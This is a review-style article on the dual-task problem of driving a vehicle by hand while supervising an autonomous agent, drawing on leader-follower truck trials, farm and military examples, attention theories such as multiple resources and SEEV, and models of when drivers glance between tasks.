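# Driving by hand while supervising an autonomous agent: dual-task performance and the effect of explanations

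## Driving one machine while overseeing another

In some jobs, a person steers one machine while supervising another that steers itself. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, call this a dual-task problem. The person could manage either task alone, but together the tasks compete for the same eyes, hands and judgement. Designers can have the self-steering machine report what it is doing and why, in the hope that the person will need to watch it less, but reading the report also takes attention that the person needs for steering.

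Highway maintenance provides an example. Crews that paint lane lines move slowly through live traffic, and a truck follows them with a crash cushion on its back, called a truck-mounted attenuator, to absorb the impact if a motorist fails to stop. To get the driver out of that truck, some American states use a pair of vehicles, with a person driving only the lead truck. According to Caltrans, California's transport department, the rear truck follows a trail of GPS positions that the lead truck leaves, while a computer controls the steering, throttle and brakes.

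The follower sometimes makes mistakes. Brown, Edara and colleagues (2023), in *AMR Leader-Follower System TMA Evaluation*, analyzed about 12 hours of log data from such trucks in Missouri. The follower lost its GPS signal between 6 and 14 times an hour, depending on the district and the software version, most often at bridges. It then estimated its position without satellites and stopped if the signal did not return within 45 seconds. It stopped automatically between 0.32 and 1.15 times an hour, mostly for this reason. On one night shift, the follower lost the signal, drifted left and drove over the fresh paint. Someone has to notice mistakes like this. *MoDOT Autonomous Leader-Follower TMA System*, from a Missouri project on operating guidelines and driver training, acknowledges that the design puts more requirements on the lead driver.

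That driver has the lead truck under **manual control**, which means continuous steering, aiming or tracking in which the person's own inputs move the machine. If the driver also looks after the follower, that is **supervision**, which means watching an agent that acts by itself, judging whether it is doing well, and stepping in when it is not. The agent can be a vehicle, a robot or a piece of software. **Teleoperation**, which means driving a remote machine by hand through a display and controls, is a form of manual control.

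*Soldier Machine Interface for Vehicle Formations* (Cosenzo, Capstick and colleagues, 2009), a US Army Research Laboratory report, makes the same distinctions for a platoon that mixes crewed and uncrewed vehicles. A driver on board can react to an obstruction at once. A teleoperator has to cope with the lag between their input and the robot's response. A supervisor gives higher-order commands, such as a set of waypoints. If the formation has to change unexpectedly, the supervised vehicle will probably halt until it has a new plan.

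Supervision can turn into teleoperation within seconds. *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*, by Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues, describes a field experiment in which a robot vehicle's course contained barrels and traffic cones. The robot's sensors could detect the barrels but not the cones, which were too short, so the soldier in charge had to spot each cone and get the robot round it. A person already driving something else would then have two machines to steer.

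### Arrangements that look similar

Drivers of partly automated cars also supervise an agent, but that agent is the car they are sitting in. The car holds its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver watches the road and takes the wheel if the car errs. The driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen. The lead-truck driver's agent may be 700 feet behind, the usual gap in one Missouri district, and the driver has to look away from the road ahead to see it.

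More capable automation lets drivers do something else until the car warns them to take over. Takeover experiments study this handover, in which control passes from the car to the driver in sequence, so the driver never has to steer one machine and judge another at the same time. *Investigating Required Transparency Information and Display Features through an Empirical Study*, a University of Michigan project at the Automotive Research Center that ended in August 2025, classes the car case as the transfer of a single task, separate from multi-agent work such as teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. In the truck pair, the driver steers their own truck throughout, and an error like the drift over wet paint may come without warning.

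Driving while using a phone is closer in one respect, because the driver steers throughout while the second task takes visual and mental attention away from driving. But ignoring the follower leaves a truck weighing several tons to continue whatever it was doing, while ignoring a message only delays a reply. The driver can also put a phone away, which is not an option when supervising. Research on phones is therefore a fair guide to how the second task affects driving, but is of little use for predicting whether the person catches an agent's mistakes.

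Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, describe automation as having turned people who performed tasks into people who supervise them. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that an automated system leaves its operator two kinds of work, monitoring and taking over. A driver who supervises an autonomous agent has both kinds of work while still driving by hand.

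### Measuring what the second task takes away

Dual-task cost is the loss of performance on a task when a person does it together with another, compared with doing it alone. As a percentage:

Dual-task cost (%) = 100 × (score alone − score with both tasks) ÷ score alone

In an invented example, a driver keeps the truck properly in its lane for 96% of a run when driving is the only task, and for 84% when also overseeing a follower. Driving performance therefore falls by 100 × (96 − 84) ÷ 96, or 12.5%. The same person notices 18 of the follower's 20 errors while parked and 12 while driving, so supervision performance falls by 100 × (18 − 12) ÷ 18, or about 33%.

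For measures where a lower number is better, such as reaction time or distance from the lane centre, the subtraction is reversed. If the average deviation from the lane centre rises from 20 to 25 centimetres, the cost is 25%, though the same drive could have produced the 12.5% above. Because a percentage cost depends on the measure, percentages from studies that measure "driving" differently can't be compared directly. Computing a cost also requires a run of each task alone. An experiment that omits those runs can only compare one version of the double task with another.

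Workload is how demanding the work is for the person. It is usually measured with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Alban and colleagues gave their soldiers after every mission. The index combines six ratings (mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, the person's own performance, effort and frustration) into one weighted average. They also asked each soldier a question over headphones about once a minute, partly to measure how much mental effort the obstacles took. Workload can rise without a rise in dual-task cost, because someone who tries harder can hold their scores on both tasks steady for a while. That person would show a dual-task cost of zero and a high workload rating, and may have little capacity left if something goes wrong.

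Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means for the task, and what is likely to happen next. The lead driver needs it for both the road and the follower, and awareness of the follower is probably the more fragile. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a "multitasking effect" in which people shift their attention away from automation, because it is often meant to free them for other tasks, and become more likely to lose track of it when those tasks compete for their attention. Here the competing task is driving, where inattention quickly causes problems, while an unsupervised agent usually continues without trouble.

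### Where people do this now

The truck pairs have moved beyond closed test tracks. *Colorado Deploys Self-Driving Crash Trucks to Protect Highway Workers* (Roads & Bridges, 2025) reports that Colorado is deploying them to remove the person from the rear truck whenever possible. *Caltrans Field Trials of the Intelligent Truck-Mounted Attenuator (ITMA)* (Torick, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes trials on public roads in California during line painting, sweeping and the placing of raised markers. The crews first ran the follower with a safety operator on board, then moved that operator into the lead vehicle. The lead vehicle had a display with camera views of the system, and the crew could recover the follower from there after an automatic stop. The lead vehicle's driver still drives by hand, but with the safety operator in the same cab, someone other than the driver may well do the supervising.

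In June 2026 the defence company Kratos finished a freight haul from Charlotte to San Diego with a human-driven lead truck and a self-driving follower. Kratos says the approach lets a single driver support several vehicles, according to Trucking Dive. But on this trip a safety rider aboard the follower supervised it, according to Trucknews' *Kratos completes cross-country autonomous platooning deployment*.

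Farming comes closer to giving one person both jobs. At harvest, a combine unloads its grain into a cart, which a second worker normally tows alongside with a tractor. PTx Trimble, a farm technology company, sells a kit called OutRun that makes the tractor driverless. A product manager interviewed in *AGCO's Trimble PTx Adds Tillage Capability to Its OutRun Autonomous Technology* (Miller, 2025) describes the combine operator's part. The operator calls the cart by touching one button on a tablet. The tractor finds its own way over ground the combine has already harvested and lines up under the spout. The operator checks a view of the two machines' relative position, starts unloading and uses buttons to place the grain. If the tractor's positioning becomes too inaccurate, it pauses, and the operator has to start it moving again once accuracy returns.

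Meanwhile the combine keeps moving through the crop. PTx Trimble's *OutRun Harvest with Autonomous Technology* (2025) states that the kit leaves the combine's own guidance and steering system unchanged. Many combines can hold a line by satellite guidance, so the amount of manual steering will differ from farm to farm. The company also promises to alert the operator to an obstacle only "if absolutely necessary", a decision that concerns the operator's attention as much as safety. In AgWeb's *Smart Harvest*, a Nebraska farmer who tested the kit says he directs the cart from the combine. A hired hand stayed in the tractor cab in case the system malfunctioned.

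In October 2025, the pilot of an F-22, a fighter with no room for a second crew member, commanded an uncrewed MQ-20 Avenger jet over a Nevada test range. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) calls this a first for the US Air Force's effort to give fighters robot wingmen. While flying the F-22, the pilot also had to use a tablet, which General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025) identifies as the interface to the drone. Lockheed Martin (2025) describes the pilot as sending "control directions" rather than flying the drone by stick. The companies paid for the demonstration themselves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*. The demonstration is good evidence that the radio link and tablet work, but it doesn't show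 how using the tablet affected the pilot's flying.

### What researchers test instead

Few experiments combine actual driving with the supervision of a separate agent. McDowell, Nunez and colleagues (2008) come close. Eleven soldiers had to control two Stryker armoured vehicles at once on a road march, one crewed and one uncrewed, while scanning for targets and planning a route for a third, simulated vehicle. With at least four tasks involved, worse performance on any of them is hard to attribute to one pair of tasks. The study was also about automating the crewed vehicle, which removes the manual driving.

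In other Army experiments, the soldiers did not drive. Erwin's *Who's driving?* reports an experiment at Fort Knox in which two soldiers rode in the back of a Stryker on autopilot while an empty one followed. In the experiment by Alban and colleagues, 13 soldiers ran a robot from inside a moving Stryker, but a trained safety driver drove the vehicle. Those soldiers felt the vehicle move but were not responsible for its path. They were probably not asked to drive because a participant who fails at the double task in a real armoured vehicle can hurt people.

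Researchers replace driving with another manual task and still have the person supervise the agent. Their choice of task determines what they can conclude about driving.

| Substitute | What the person does by hand | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | Steers a figure on a screen | Constant steering, with a visible penalty for looking away | The weight and momentum of a vehicle, physical danger, the view to the sides |
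| Gunnery station | Finds targets near their own vehicle and aims at them | Visual search and aiming, in a job that a vehicle crew really has | A path to hold; there can be quiet gaps between targets |
| Tracking task | Keeps a cursor on a moving mark with a joystick | Correction from moment to moment, with an error score at every instant | Other traffic, hazards, the road ahead, the choice of speed |

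In one experiment on explanations, participants played the arcade game Snake as the manual task. Joyner (2006) used the gunnery station and compared gunnery alone with gunnery while watching, managing or teleoperating a robot. In the Michigan project, a simulated AI helper takes over a share of the person's own two tasks, so the person works with the agent on the same job instead of overseeing a separate vehicle.

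These losses probably push the results in different directions. Gunnery may make the combination look easier than it is, because a gunner can check on a robot between targets with little effect on the shooting, while a driver on a bending road gets no such gaps. Tracking may make it look harder, because a driver can slow down before taking a longer look at the follower, while someone chasing a cursor has to keep to the speed the experimenter set. In a game, a crash only loses points, which may tempt people into longer looks at the agent than they would risk when driving a truck.

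## Why the two tasks interfere

Whether gunnery or a tracking task is a fair substitute for driving depends on why driving interferes with supervising an agent. If the two tasks compete for general mental effort, any manual task of equal difficulty can replace driving. But if they interfere because both need the driver's eyes, or because both need a decision at the same moment, the substitute has to make the same demands as driving at the same times. The four main psychological accounts of this interference disagree about which changes to an agent's display would help the driver.

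### One pool of effort

In *Attention and Effort*, Daniel Kahneman (1973) treated attention as a limited supply of mental effort that a person can divide among several activities. Harder activities need more of it. How the person divides it depends on their intentions and on habits, such as turning towards anything that moves suddenly. The supply grows when tasks get harder, but by less than they require. Two tasks can therefore interfere well before the person reaches their limit, and the shortfall grows with the tasks' combined difficulty.

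Kahneman's capacity theory predicts that drivers will supervise the agent less well on harder roads, however the agent presents its information. Kahneman also proposed that people put less effort into monitoring their surroundings as the main task demands more. A driver steering a truck through a narrow lane closure might then miss a change on the follower's display while looking straight at it.

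Kahneman thought that effort depends more on the task than on the person's will. He invited readers to multiply 83 by 27 in their heads, then to imagine that their life depended on remembering four digits for ten seconds. He suggested that even then they could not work as hard at remembering the digits as at the multiplication. He and two colleagues also measured pupil size, which rises with effort, while people worked for either two cents or ten cents a trial. The larger sum had a marginal effect in an easy task and none in a harder one. Kahneman called this evidence far from conclusive. If his view holds for supervision, even a conscientious driver will put little effort into supervising a follower that is behaving well, and telling the driver to try harder won't change much.

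*Is attention really effort* (2018) argues that a central weakness of *Attention and Effort* is that it does not clearly define effort. Kahneman himself did not think that a single pool of effort could explain all interference. He described an experiment in which the psychologist Lee Brooks asked people to remember a line drawing and classify each corner with a yes or a no. Pointing to printed words was much harder than speaking the answers. When people classified the words of a remembered sentence instead, speaking was the hardest way to answer. Difficulty alone can't explain that reversal. Kahneman called it structural interference, meaning that the tasks need the same mechanism as well as drawing on the same effort.

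### Several separate resources

Christopher Wickens made structural interference the basis of a theory. He compared more than 50 experiments, looking at how far the paired tasks used the same mental structures and whether making one task harder damaged the other. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, sets out four distinctions between resources:

- **Stage:** perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and making a response.
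- **Code:** spatial activity uses different resources from verbal activity.
- **Sense:** seeing uses different resources from hearing.
- **Visual channel:** focal vision picks out detail and reads text, while ambient vision covers the whole field of view and registers movement and orientation.

Tasks that differ on more of these distinctions should combine better. Steering uses ambient vision, spatial thinking and the hands. Checking the follower on a camera view uses focal vision and, like steering, spatial thinking. A spoken report uses hearing and verbal thinking, so it should disturb steering less than the camera view, even if both are equally hard to follow. If all tasks drew on a single pool of effort, there would be no reason to expect that difference. Wickens does not claim that tasks using different senses combine perfectly, because sight and hearing still share some perceptual resources.

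### One decision at a time

Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, traces the main limit to choosing a response. In the standard experiment, people respond as quickly as they can to two signals that arrive close together. As the gap between the signals shrinks, the second response gets slower, often by nearly one millisecond for every millisecond taken off the gap. This delay, called the psychological refractory period, occurs even when one signal is a light and the other a tone, or when one response uses the voice and the other a foot. The person can perceive the second signal while still dealing with the first, but has to wait before choosing a response to it.

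Suppose the follower starts to drift and a car ahead brakes 0.1 seconds later. If the driver recognises both events equally quickly and needs 0.3 seconds to choose a response to the drift, the decision to brake starts 0.2 seconds late. In that time, a truck at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres. A spoken warning of the drift would not remove the delay.

Levy, Pashler and Boer (2006), in *Central Interference in Driving*, looked for the effect in a driving simulator. Participants braked when the lead car's brake lights came on, and also reported how many times a light or sound had occurred, by hand or by voice. They braked more slowly when the two tasks came closer together, as Pashler's theory predicts. Switching between light and sound, or between hand and voice, had large effects on the reporting task, which fits Wickens's theory. Both kinds of interference may well occur when someone drives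 while supervising an agent.

Steering may consist of many small decisions with gaps between them, even though it looks continuous. Pashler points out that two tasks can then run together with almost no loss in performance, provided their decisions don't coincide. On this account, supervision has little effect for long stretches, then delays a response when the car and the agent both require one. The delay might not show up at all in an average over several minutes. Averages also make the theories hard to tell apart, because switching the whole decision mechanism between tasks produces much the same totals as dividing a resource between them.

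### Interleaved threads

Dario Salvucci and Niels Taatgen's 2008 theory of threaded cognition treats each task as a thread, a sequence of small steps. Several threads can be active at once, but each mental module, such as vision, memory or control of the hands, serves only one thread at a time. A thread uses a module for one step and then releases it. Delays arise when two threads need the same module at the same time. The theory therefore has several bottlenecks, whereas Pashler emphasizes one.

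While the driver of the lead truck reads the follower's display, steering corrections get no new visual information, and the truck's position error can grow until the driver looks back at the road. A spoken report leaves vision free, but the driver may still have to recall what it refers to, and any other task that needs memory has to wait. Timing therefore matters as much as the type of display. A long message that the driver can take in piece by piece might do less harm than a short one that needs an answer during a lane change.

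### Calculating the interference

*Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control, Hazard Awareness* (Horrey and Wickens, 2003) turns the theory of separate resources into a four-step calculation. It covers eight resources: focal vision, ambient vision, spatial hearing, verbal hearing, spatial thinking, verbal thinking, manual response and spoken response.

1. Rate how much each task needs each resource, with 0 for none, 1 for some, and 2 or more for heavier use.
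2. Add up the ratings for both tasks. The result is the demand score.
3. Take every pairing of a resource that one task uses with a resource that the other uses. Look up the pairing in a table called the conflict matrix and add up the values. A value of 0 would mean perfect sharing, and 1 means that sharing is impossible, as with two spoken responses at once.
4. Add the demand score and the conflict score. The total predicts the interference.

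In symbols, where D is a demand rating and c is a value from the conflict matrix:

Interference = ΣD(driving) + ΣD(supervision) + Σc(all pairings that both tasks use)

Horrey and Wickens rate driving on a quiet, straight road at 1 each for focal vision, ambient vision, spatial thinking and manual response, a total of 4. The supervision ratings are illustrative. Watching a visual display of the agent gets 2 for focal vision and 1 for spatial thinking, and listening to spoken reports gets 2 for verbal hearing and 1 for verbal thinking, so each adds 3 to the demand score. The conflict values come from the published matrix.

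| Supervision uses | Driving: focal vision | Driving: ambient vision | Driving: spatial thinking | Driving: manual response | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Display: focal vision | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Display: spatial thinking | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Speech: verbal hearing | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Speech: verbal thinking | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

For the display, the total is 4 + 3 + 2.5 + 2.6 = 12.1. For the spoken reports, it is 4 + 3 + 1.7 + 2.2 = 10.9. Demand is equal, so the whole difference comes from conflict. The totals have no unit and can only be used to rank arrangements, not to determine whether 10.9 is safe or whether driving or supervision will suffer.

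A small change to the ratings can reverse the ranking. Suppose the report is "follower drifting left" and the driver has to picture where that puts the truck. Spatial thinking then gets a rating of 1, which adds 1 to demand and 2.6 to conflict, and the total for speech rises to 14.5. The advantage of speech depends on whether the driver can use the words directly or has to turn them back into a picture. The matrix also has no entry for touch, so it can't be used to rank a vibrating seat against either option.

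### How well the predictions have done

Horrey and Wickens compared the calculation with results from 25 drivers in a simulator. The drivers followed city streets, straight rural roads and curved rural roads while reading back phone numbers of 4, 7 or 10 digits. The numbers appeared just below the horizon or on a screen near the middle console, or played through the car's speakers. The drivers were told to put safe driving first. The three types of road and three ways of presenting the numbers gave nine combinations. Interference was measured as how much worse drivers did each task when doing both than when doing it alone.

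The calculation accounted for 85% of the variation in how much the phone-number responses slowed, though Wickens's later article gives 92% for the same task. The calculation accounted for 98% of the variation in how much responses to road hazards slowed, but hazards were rare, and that figure came from only three data points, one for each way of presenting the numbers. A straight line will often pass close to three points, even when the relationship is weak. For lane keeping, the calculation accounted for only 2%.

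These results bear on an objection from David Navon, who developed a mathematical theory of multiple resources with Daniel Gopher in 1979 but later argued that resources can explain any result after the fact. A theorist can say that two tasks share a resource if they interfere and use different ones if they don't, and can invent another resource whenever the existing list fails. Wickens, for example, describes a rival model by David Boles with 17 resources.

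Wickens requires each distinction on his list to correspond to a known division in the brain and to a choice that a designer can make, such as between speech and text. The conflict matrix adds a further safeguard, because fixing its ratings before an experiment produces a ranking that the results can contradict. Navon's objection is then much weaker.

The simulator test provides only part of that safeguard. Horrey and Wickens had already reported the driving results in 2002, and they acknowledge that setting the ratings and conflict values takes expertise. The prediction also depends on how the scores are scaled. For city driving, their published ratings give raw totals of 16.3 with the console screen and 17.5 with speech, so speech comes out worse. But they rescale the scores before adding them. If both demand and conflict run from 0 to 1 across the nine combinations, the console screen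 scores 1.6 and speech 1.0, so the console screen comes out worse. The raw conflict scores differ by only 0.8, and rescaling stretches that difference across the full range. A prediction that depends this heavily on scaling should be tested on new data, with every choice fixed beforehand.

An earlier comparison points to the same weakness. Wickens, Larish and Contorer (1989), in *Predictive Performance Models and Multiple Task Performance*, used a multitask helicopter simulation to test the assumptions behind five models, and concluded that the most important was how a model coded the demand of each task. Stasch, Mack and Hilla (2025), in *Always in (partner) action*, argue more broadly that resource theories mainly describe losses in performance and do not explain the mechanism behind them. The calculation is still useful for comparing two displays early in a design, especially if the designer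 repeats it with different plausible ratings, but it is weak evidence that the mind contains exactly these eight resources.

### Normal lane keeping can hide a loss

The model's failure to predict lane keeping may be the most useful result for supervision. Horrey and Wickens interpret it as a sign that drivers protected lane keeping, the continuous part of the job, and let the phone task and hazard responses suffer. Wickens adds that ambient vision lets a driver stay in lane while glancing down. He also says that the tested version of the model lacked separate focal and ambient channels, but the published matrix includes both, so that part of his explanation is doubtful.

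Lane keeping may have been harmed despite the weak fit, since the fit would also be weak if every display harmed it equally. But Johan Engström and colleagues' cognitive control hypothesis would lead us to expect slower hazard responses alongside lane keeping that did not follow the predicted load. Under this hypothesis, mental load harms the parts of driving that need deliberate control and largely spares those that practice has made automatic. An experienced driver holds a lane on an ordinary road mostly automatically but needs deliberate control to respond to an unusual hazard.

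Two of the simulator study's three displays also took drivers' eyes off the road, so the study did not test this idea in isolation. Levy, Pashler and Boer found that braking for a lead car, though simple and well practised, slowed when another task came close in time. This fits the hypothesis only if braking quickly in response to a light counts as deliberate control, and classifying tasks after the results are known leaves the hypothesis open to Navon's objection as well.

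Judging an agent is probably one of the vulnerable tasks. The driver has to compare what the follower is doing with what it should be doing, often in a situation that practice has not covered, and the follower's errors are as irregular as road hazards. A driver could therefore stay in lane but fail to notice the follower drifting over wet paint. An experimenter who measures only lane position would conclude that the two tasks did not interfere, and a system that uses steering to detect an overloaded driver could miss the overload for the same reason. Tests need to include both road hazards and errors by the agent.

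### The cost of switching back

When the driver can't do both tasks at once, they have to alternate, and after each switch they have to recover the state of the task they return to. Someone who looks back at the follower after twenty seconds has to work out where it is, whether it still has a GPS signal, and whether a stop was planned. They then have to reassess the road, where a gap in traffic may have closed. The time and accuracy lost in this recovery, before useful work can resume, are called the switching cost. This loss adds to the time spent looking away, so two short checks can disrupt driving and supervision more than one check of the same total length.

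Just expecting to switch tasks can also impair performance. Kahneman describes an experiment by Donald Broadbent in which people often failed at a coding task while waiting for a buzzer. In another, by Robert Malmo, people who expected to change from one kind of tracking to another tracked less well than those who did not. Both tasks were far simpler than driving, but they suggest that a driver who has to be ready to rescue the follower may perform worse even on a shift when it never needs rescuing.

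Stasch and colleagues describe a trade-off between stable and flexible control of attention. Stable control protects the current task from distraction but makes switching harder, and flexible control does the reverse. They studied 38 people, nearly all officer cadets, on a basic flight simulation. The manual task was joystick tracking. Participants also watched gauges and warning buttons, answered radio messages and managed fuel. In one condition they had to put tracking first, and in the other they had to attend to every task equally. Feedback rewarded fewer eye movements between tasks in the first condition and more in the second.

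The control mode affected individual performance, as Stasch and colleagues had expected. The study used gauges and fuel pumps rather than an autonomous vehicle, so the result applies only to how people divide attention, not to how they judge an agent's decisions. Still, it suggests that an instruction such as "the road comes first", besides ranking the two tasks, may make the driver slower to pick up the follower's situation when a check is due, which would make the timing of those checks important.

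## How people time their glances between driving and the agent

The driver of a lead truck has to keep deciding when to switch between looking at the road and looking at the follower's display, because uncertainty about the road or the follower grows while the driver is looking at the other.

### Senders's rule and the occlusion helmet

In the 1960s, the psychologist John Senders studied how often people need to look at something that changes. For instrument panels, he started from the sampling theorem of communications engineering. If a signal never varies faster than W cycles a second, an observer can reconstruct it by sampling it 2W times a second. For example, if the follower swings from side to side at most once every 20 seconds, the lead driver would need to look every 10 seconds.

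That number of looks is right for an observer who wants to know the whole movement and never forgets anything. A driver may need fewer looks, because they only need to know whether the follower has left its path. But people forget what they saw, so they need to look more often than an observer with perfect memory would for the same task.

In *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving* (1967), Senders and his colleagues used a method called occlusion, in which drivers wore a helmet with a visor that blocked their view and lifted for brief looks. In one version, the speed was fixed and the drivers chose when to look. In another, the experimenters fixed the timing of the looks and the drivers chose their speed. Drivers looked more often at higher speeds and slowed down when the looks came further apart. Senders explained both results by proposing that drivers become more uncertain while their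 view is blocked, faster at higher speeds, and that they look or slow down when the uncertainty reaches the most they will tolerate.

Occlusion is a fair but imperfect stand-in for a glance at an agent. The visor also blocks ambient vision, so it may make looking away seem harder than it is. But it may also make looking away seem easier, because a driver behind a visor can keep thinking about the road, while a driver judging the follower has to think about the follower too.

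### What attracts the next glance

Senders's sampling rule depends only on how fast things change. Wickens and several colleagues later developed a broader model for pilots, called SEEV after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. A common form is:

P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(A) is how strongly an area attracts the eyes. The capital letters on the right are ratings of that area, and the small letters are weights for how much each factor counts. Here are invented ratings for a lead driver, with every weight set to 1:

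| Term | Meaning | Road ahead | Follower's display |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Salience (S) | How much the area stands out, for instance by flashing | 1 | 1 |
| Effort (EF) | How far the eyes or head have to move to reach it | 0 | 2 |
| Expectancy (EX) | How often it is likely to show something new | 3 | 1 |
| Value (V) | How much that information matters to the driver's tasks | 3 | 2 |
| S − EF + EX + V | | 7 | 2 |

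Dividing each total by the sum of both gives a predicted share of looking time of 78% for the road and 22% for the display. Moving the display closer to the windscreen might reduce its effort rating to 1, which would raise its share to 30%. Making it flash in its original position might instead raise its salience to 3 and its share to 36%, whether or not it had anything useful to show. An ideal observer would consider only expectancy and value, not salience or effort. A good display is therefore easy to look at and noticeable only when it matters.

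A reliable agent's display rarely shows anything new, so expectancy is low. Under this model, the driver will keep looking at it only if the value of catching an error is high enough to compensate.

In *Modeling Drivers' Visual Attention Allocation While Interacting with In-Vehicle Technologies* (2006), Horrey, Wickens and Kyle Consalus tested the model with two driving-simulator experiments. They varied how much information each task supplied and which task drivers had to prioritize. The model accounted for about 95% of the variation in where drivers looked, and priority clearly affected their glances. Drivers looked at the in-vehicle display more when it supplied more information, but they did not look at the road more when lane keeping was more demanding, probably because they could do much of it with ambient vision. Judging a follower on a screen needs focal vision, so drivers should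 look at that screen more when it supplies more information, as they did with the in-vehicle display.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because drivers look at the road far more than at anything else, and a model that gets this difference right will already account for much of the variation. The in-vehicle task also did not involve an agent that could make mistakes.

In *Supervisors' Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy*, Bao, Fang and colleagues (2019) tested a related model on supervision without manual control. Fourteen students watched the speeds of four subway ventilation fans during a simulated fire. When a fan ran too fast, they had one second to press the right key and earn points according to the fan's importance. The model combines each display's importance with the viewer's uncertainty about it, and Bao and colleagues report that it agreed well with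 the students' allocation of attention. In their formula, attention rises steeply as importance approaches its maximum of 1, and a display rated 1 would receive all of it. A driver in a road emergency may well attend only to the road and not look at the follower at all.

### Why the gaps between checks matter

SEEV predicts how much of the time a driver looks at the agent, but not how long the gaps between looks are. Suppose an agent's error can be corrected for 10 seconds, and each check takes 1.5 seconds. With regular checks, where T is the time from the start of one check to the start of the next:

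Share of errors caught = 10 ÷ T, up to a maximum of 100%

Share of time spent checking = 1.5 ÷ T

A driver who checks the agent every 20 seconds catches in time only the errors that begin in the 10 seconds before a check. That is half the errors, and the checks take 7.5% of the driver's time. Checking every 10 seconds catches all the errors in time but takes 15%.

| Timing of checks | Errors caught | Time spent checking |
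|---|---:|---:|
| Every 20 seconds | 50% | 7.5% |
| Every 10 seconds | 100% | 15% |
| Every 5 seconds | 100% | 30% |
| Gaps of 5 and 15 seconds in turn | 75% | 15% |
| At random, 10 seconds apart on average | 63% | 15% |

The checking patterns in the last two rows take as much time as checking every 10 seconds but catch fewer errors. With gaps of 5 and 15 seconds, the driver misses any error that begins in the first 5 seconds of a long gap, and the short gaps can't make up for this. Drivers will often check irregularly, because a bend or a braking car can make them delay looking at the follower.

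These figures assume that errors begin at random moments, that no alarm sounds, that the driver recognises every error they look at, and that correcting it takes no extra time. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to recognise an error, the check must start within 8.5 seconds of the error beginning. Checking every 10 seconds then catches only 85% of errors, and catching every error takes about 18% of the driver's time. An error also counts as caught if the driver notices it after nine seconds, when the follower may already have ruined a lot of fresh paint.

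Checking at irregular intervals can be better when errors are predictable. The Missouri follower had most of its GPS trouble at bridges, so a driver who checks at every bridge and less often elsewhere could catch more errors in the same amount of time. The best interval also depends on the agent's neglect time, which is how long it performs acceptably without attention.

### A model that learns when to look back

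*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) models when a driver switches between tasks. Its "supervisor" is the part of the driver's mind that decides where to look, not a person overseeing a robot. The model has three parts, each of which learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties.

1. The driving agent steers a simulated car and controls its speed. It gets no penalty while the car is on the road and close to the speed limit, and loses a point for every tenth of a second off the road. In training, it also has to drive without vision for random periods of 0.2 to 5 seconds.
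2. The search agent looks for an item on a grid on the car's display. It loses points for the time it takes and gains points for finishing.
3. The supervisor moves visual attention between the two tasks. It learns to maximise their combined reward, in which driving rewards count five times.

The supervisor has no direct information about the road or the grid. It has only each agent's value, which is the total reward that the agent expects from now on:

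Value = expected (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less.

While the simulated driver looks at the display, the driving agent has to estimate the car's position from memory. At each step, noise in the steering and in the driver's sense of time adds to the uncertainty:

New uncertainty = √(old uncertainty² + steering noise² + timing noise²)

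The driving agent has learned that uncertainty often leads to penalties, so its value estimate falls as uncertainty grows, before the car leaves the road. The supervisor can therefore look back at the road soon enough. The limit on uncertainty resembles Senders's threshold, but it also depends on how much the driver stands to gain from the other task. Each switch requires a 0.2-second eye movement, and after looking back the driver needs several observations to become sure of the car's position again.

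Jokinen and colleagues first compared the model with people in a driving simulator, who drove at 60 or 120 km/h on a gently curved road while searching a display of 6 or 9 items for a target that was either present or missing. Across the eight conditions, the model accounted for 89% of the variation in average glance length and 93% of the variation in search time. It predicted the effect of looking away on driving less well, accounting for only 53% of the variation in the car's distance from the lane centre and sometimes underestimating that distance.

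The researchers then tested the model, without retuning its parameters, on 27,676 touchscreen interactions from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. Drivers took shorter glances at higher speeds and longer ones when lane-centring assistance was on, and the model predicted both effects. In the model, the driving value falls more slowly with assistance on, so the supervisor keeps the eyes on the display longer and the search finishes sooner.

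The model's fit to the road data was 97%, but this comes from six averages, one for each of three speed ranges with and without lane centring. Its typical error in glance length was 1.7 on the road and 0.11 in the simulator. The paper gives no unit for either figure, but if both are in seconds, the model predicts the pattern of glances on real roads much better than their length. Adaptive cruise control also set the speed in the lane-centring drives, so the longer glances can't be attributed to lane centring alone. Drivers may also have switched the assistance on when the road was easy.

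If the effect is real, drivers of lead trucks fitted with lane centring would probably take longer glances at the follower. This would help supervision if they used the extra time to judge the follower better, but they would also be slower to see a hazard ahead.

The model needs one more part to represent a driver supervising an agent. The grid of items stays the same while the driver watches the road, so the search loses only time. But a follower can drift while unwatched, so the model would also have to lower the value of supervision during that time, as it does for driving when the driver looks away from the road. The driver would then be choosing between two growing uncertainties, which neither data set tests.

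### Do people adapt their glances?

Kulomäki, Oksama and colleagues (2021), in *Attention control in a demanding dynamic time-sharing environment*, tracked the eyes of 19 students who watched four displays at once. On each display, a pointer moved towards a mark, and the student had to reset it with a mouse click when it reached the mark, about every 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds depending on the display. Nobody told the students which display mattered most, but they looked more at the busier ones from the very first trials. In a second experiment, 18 other students did the same even though the displays changed places after every trial.

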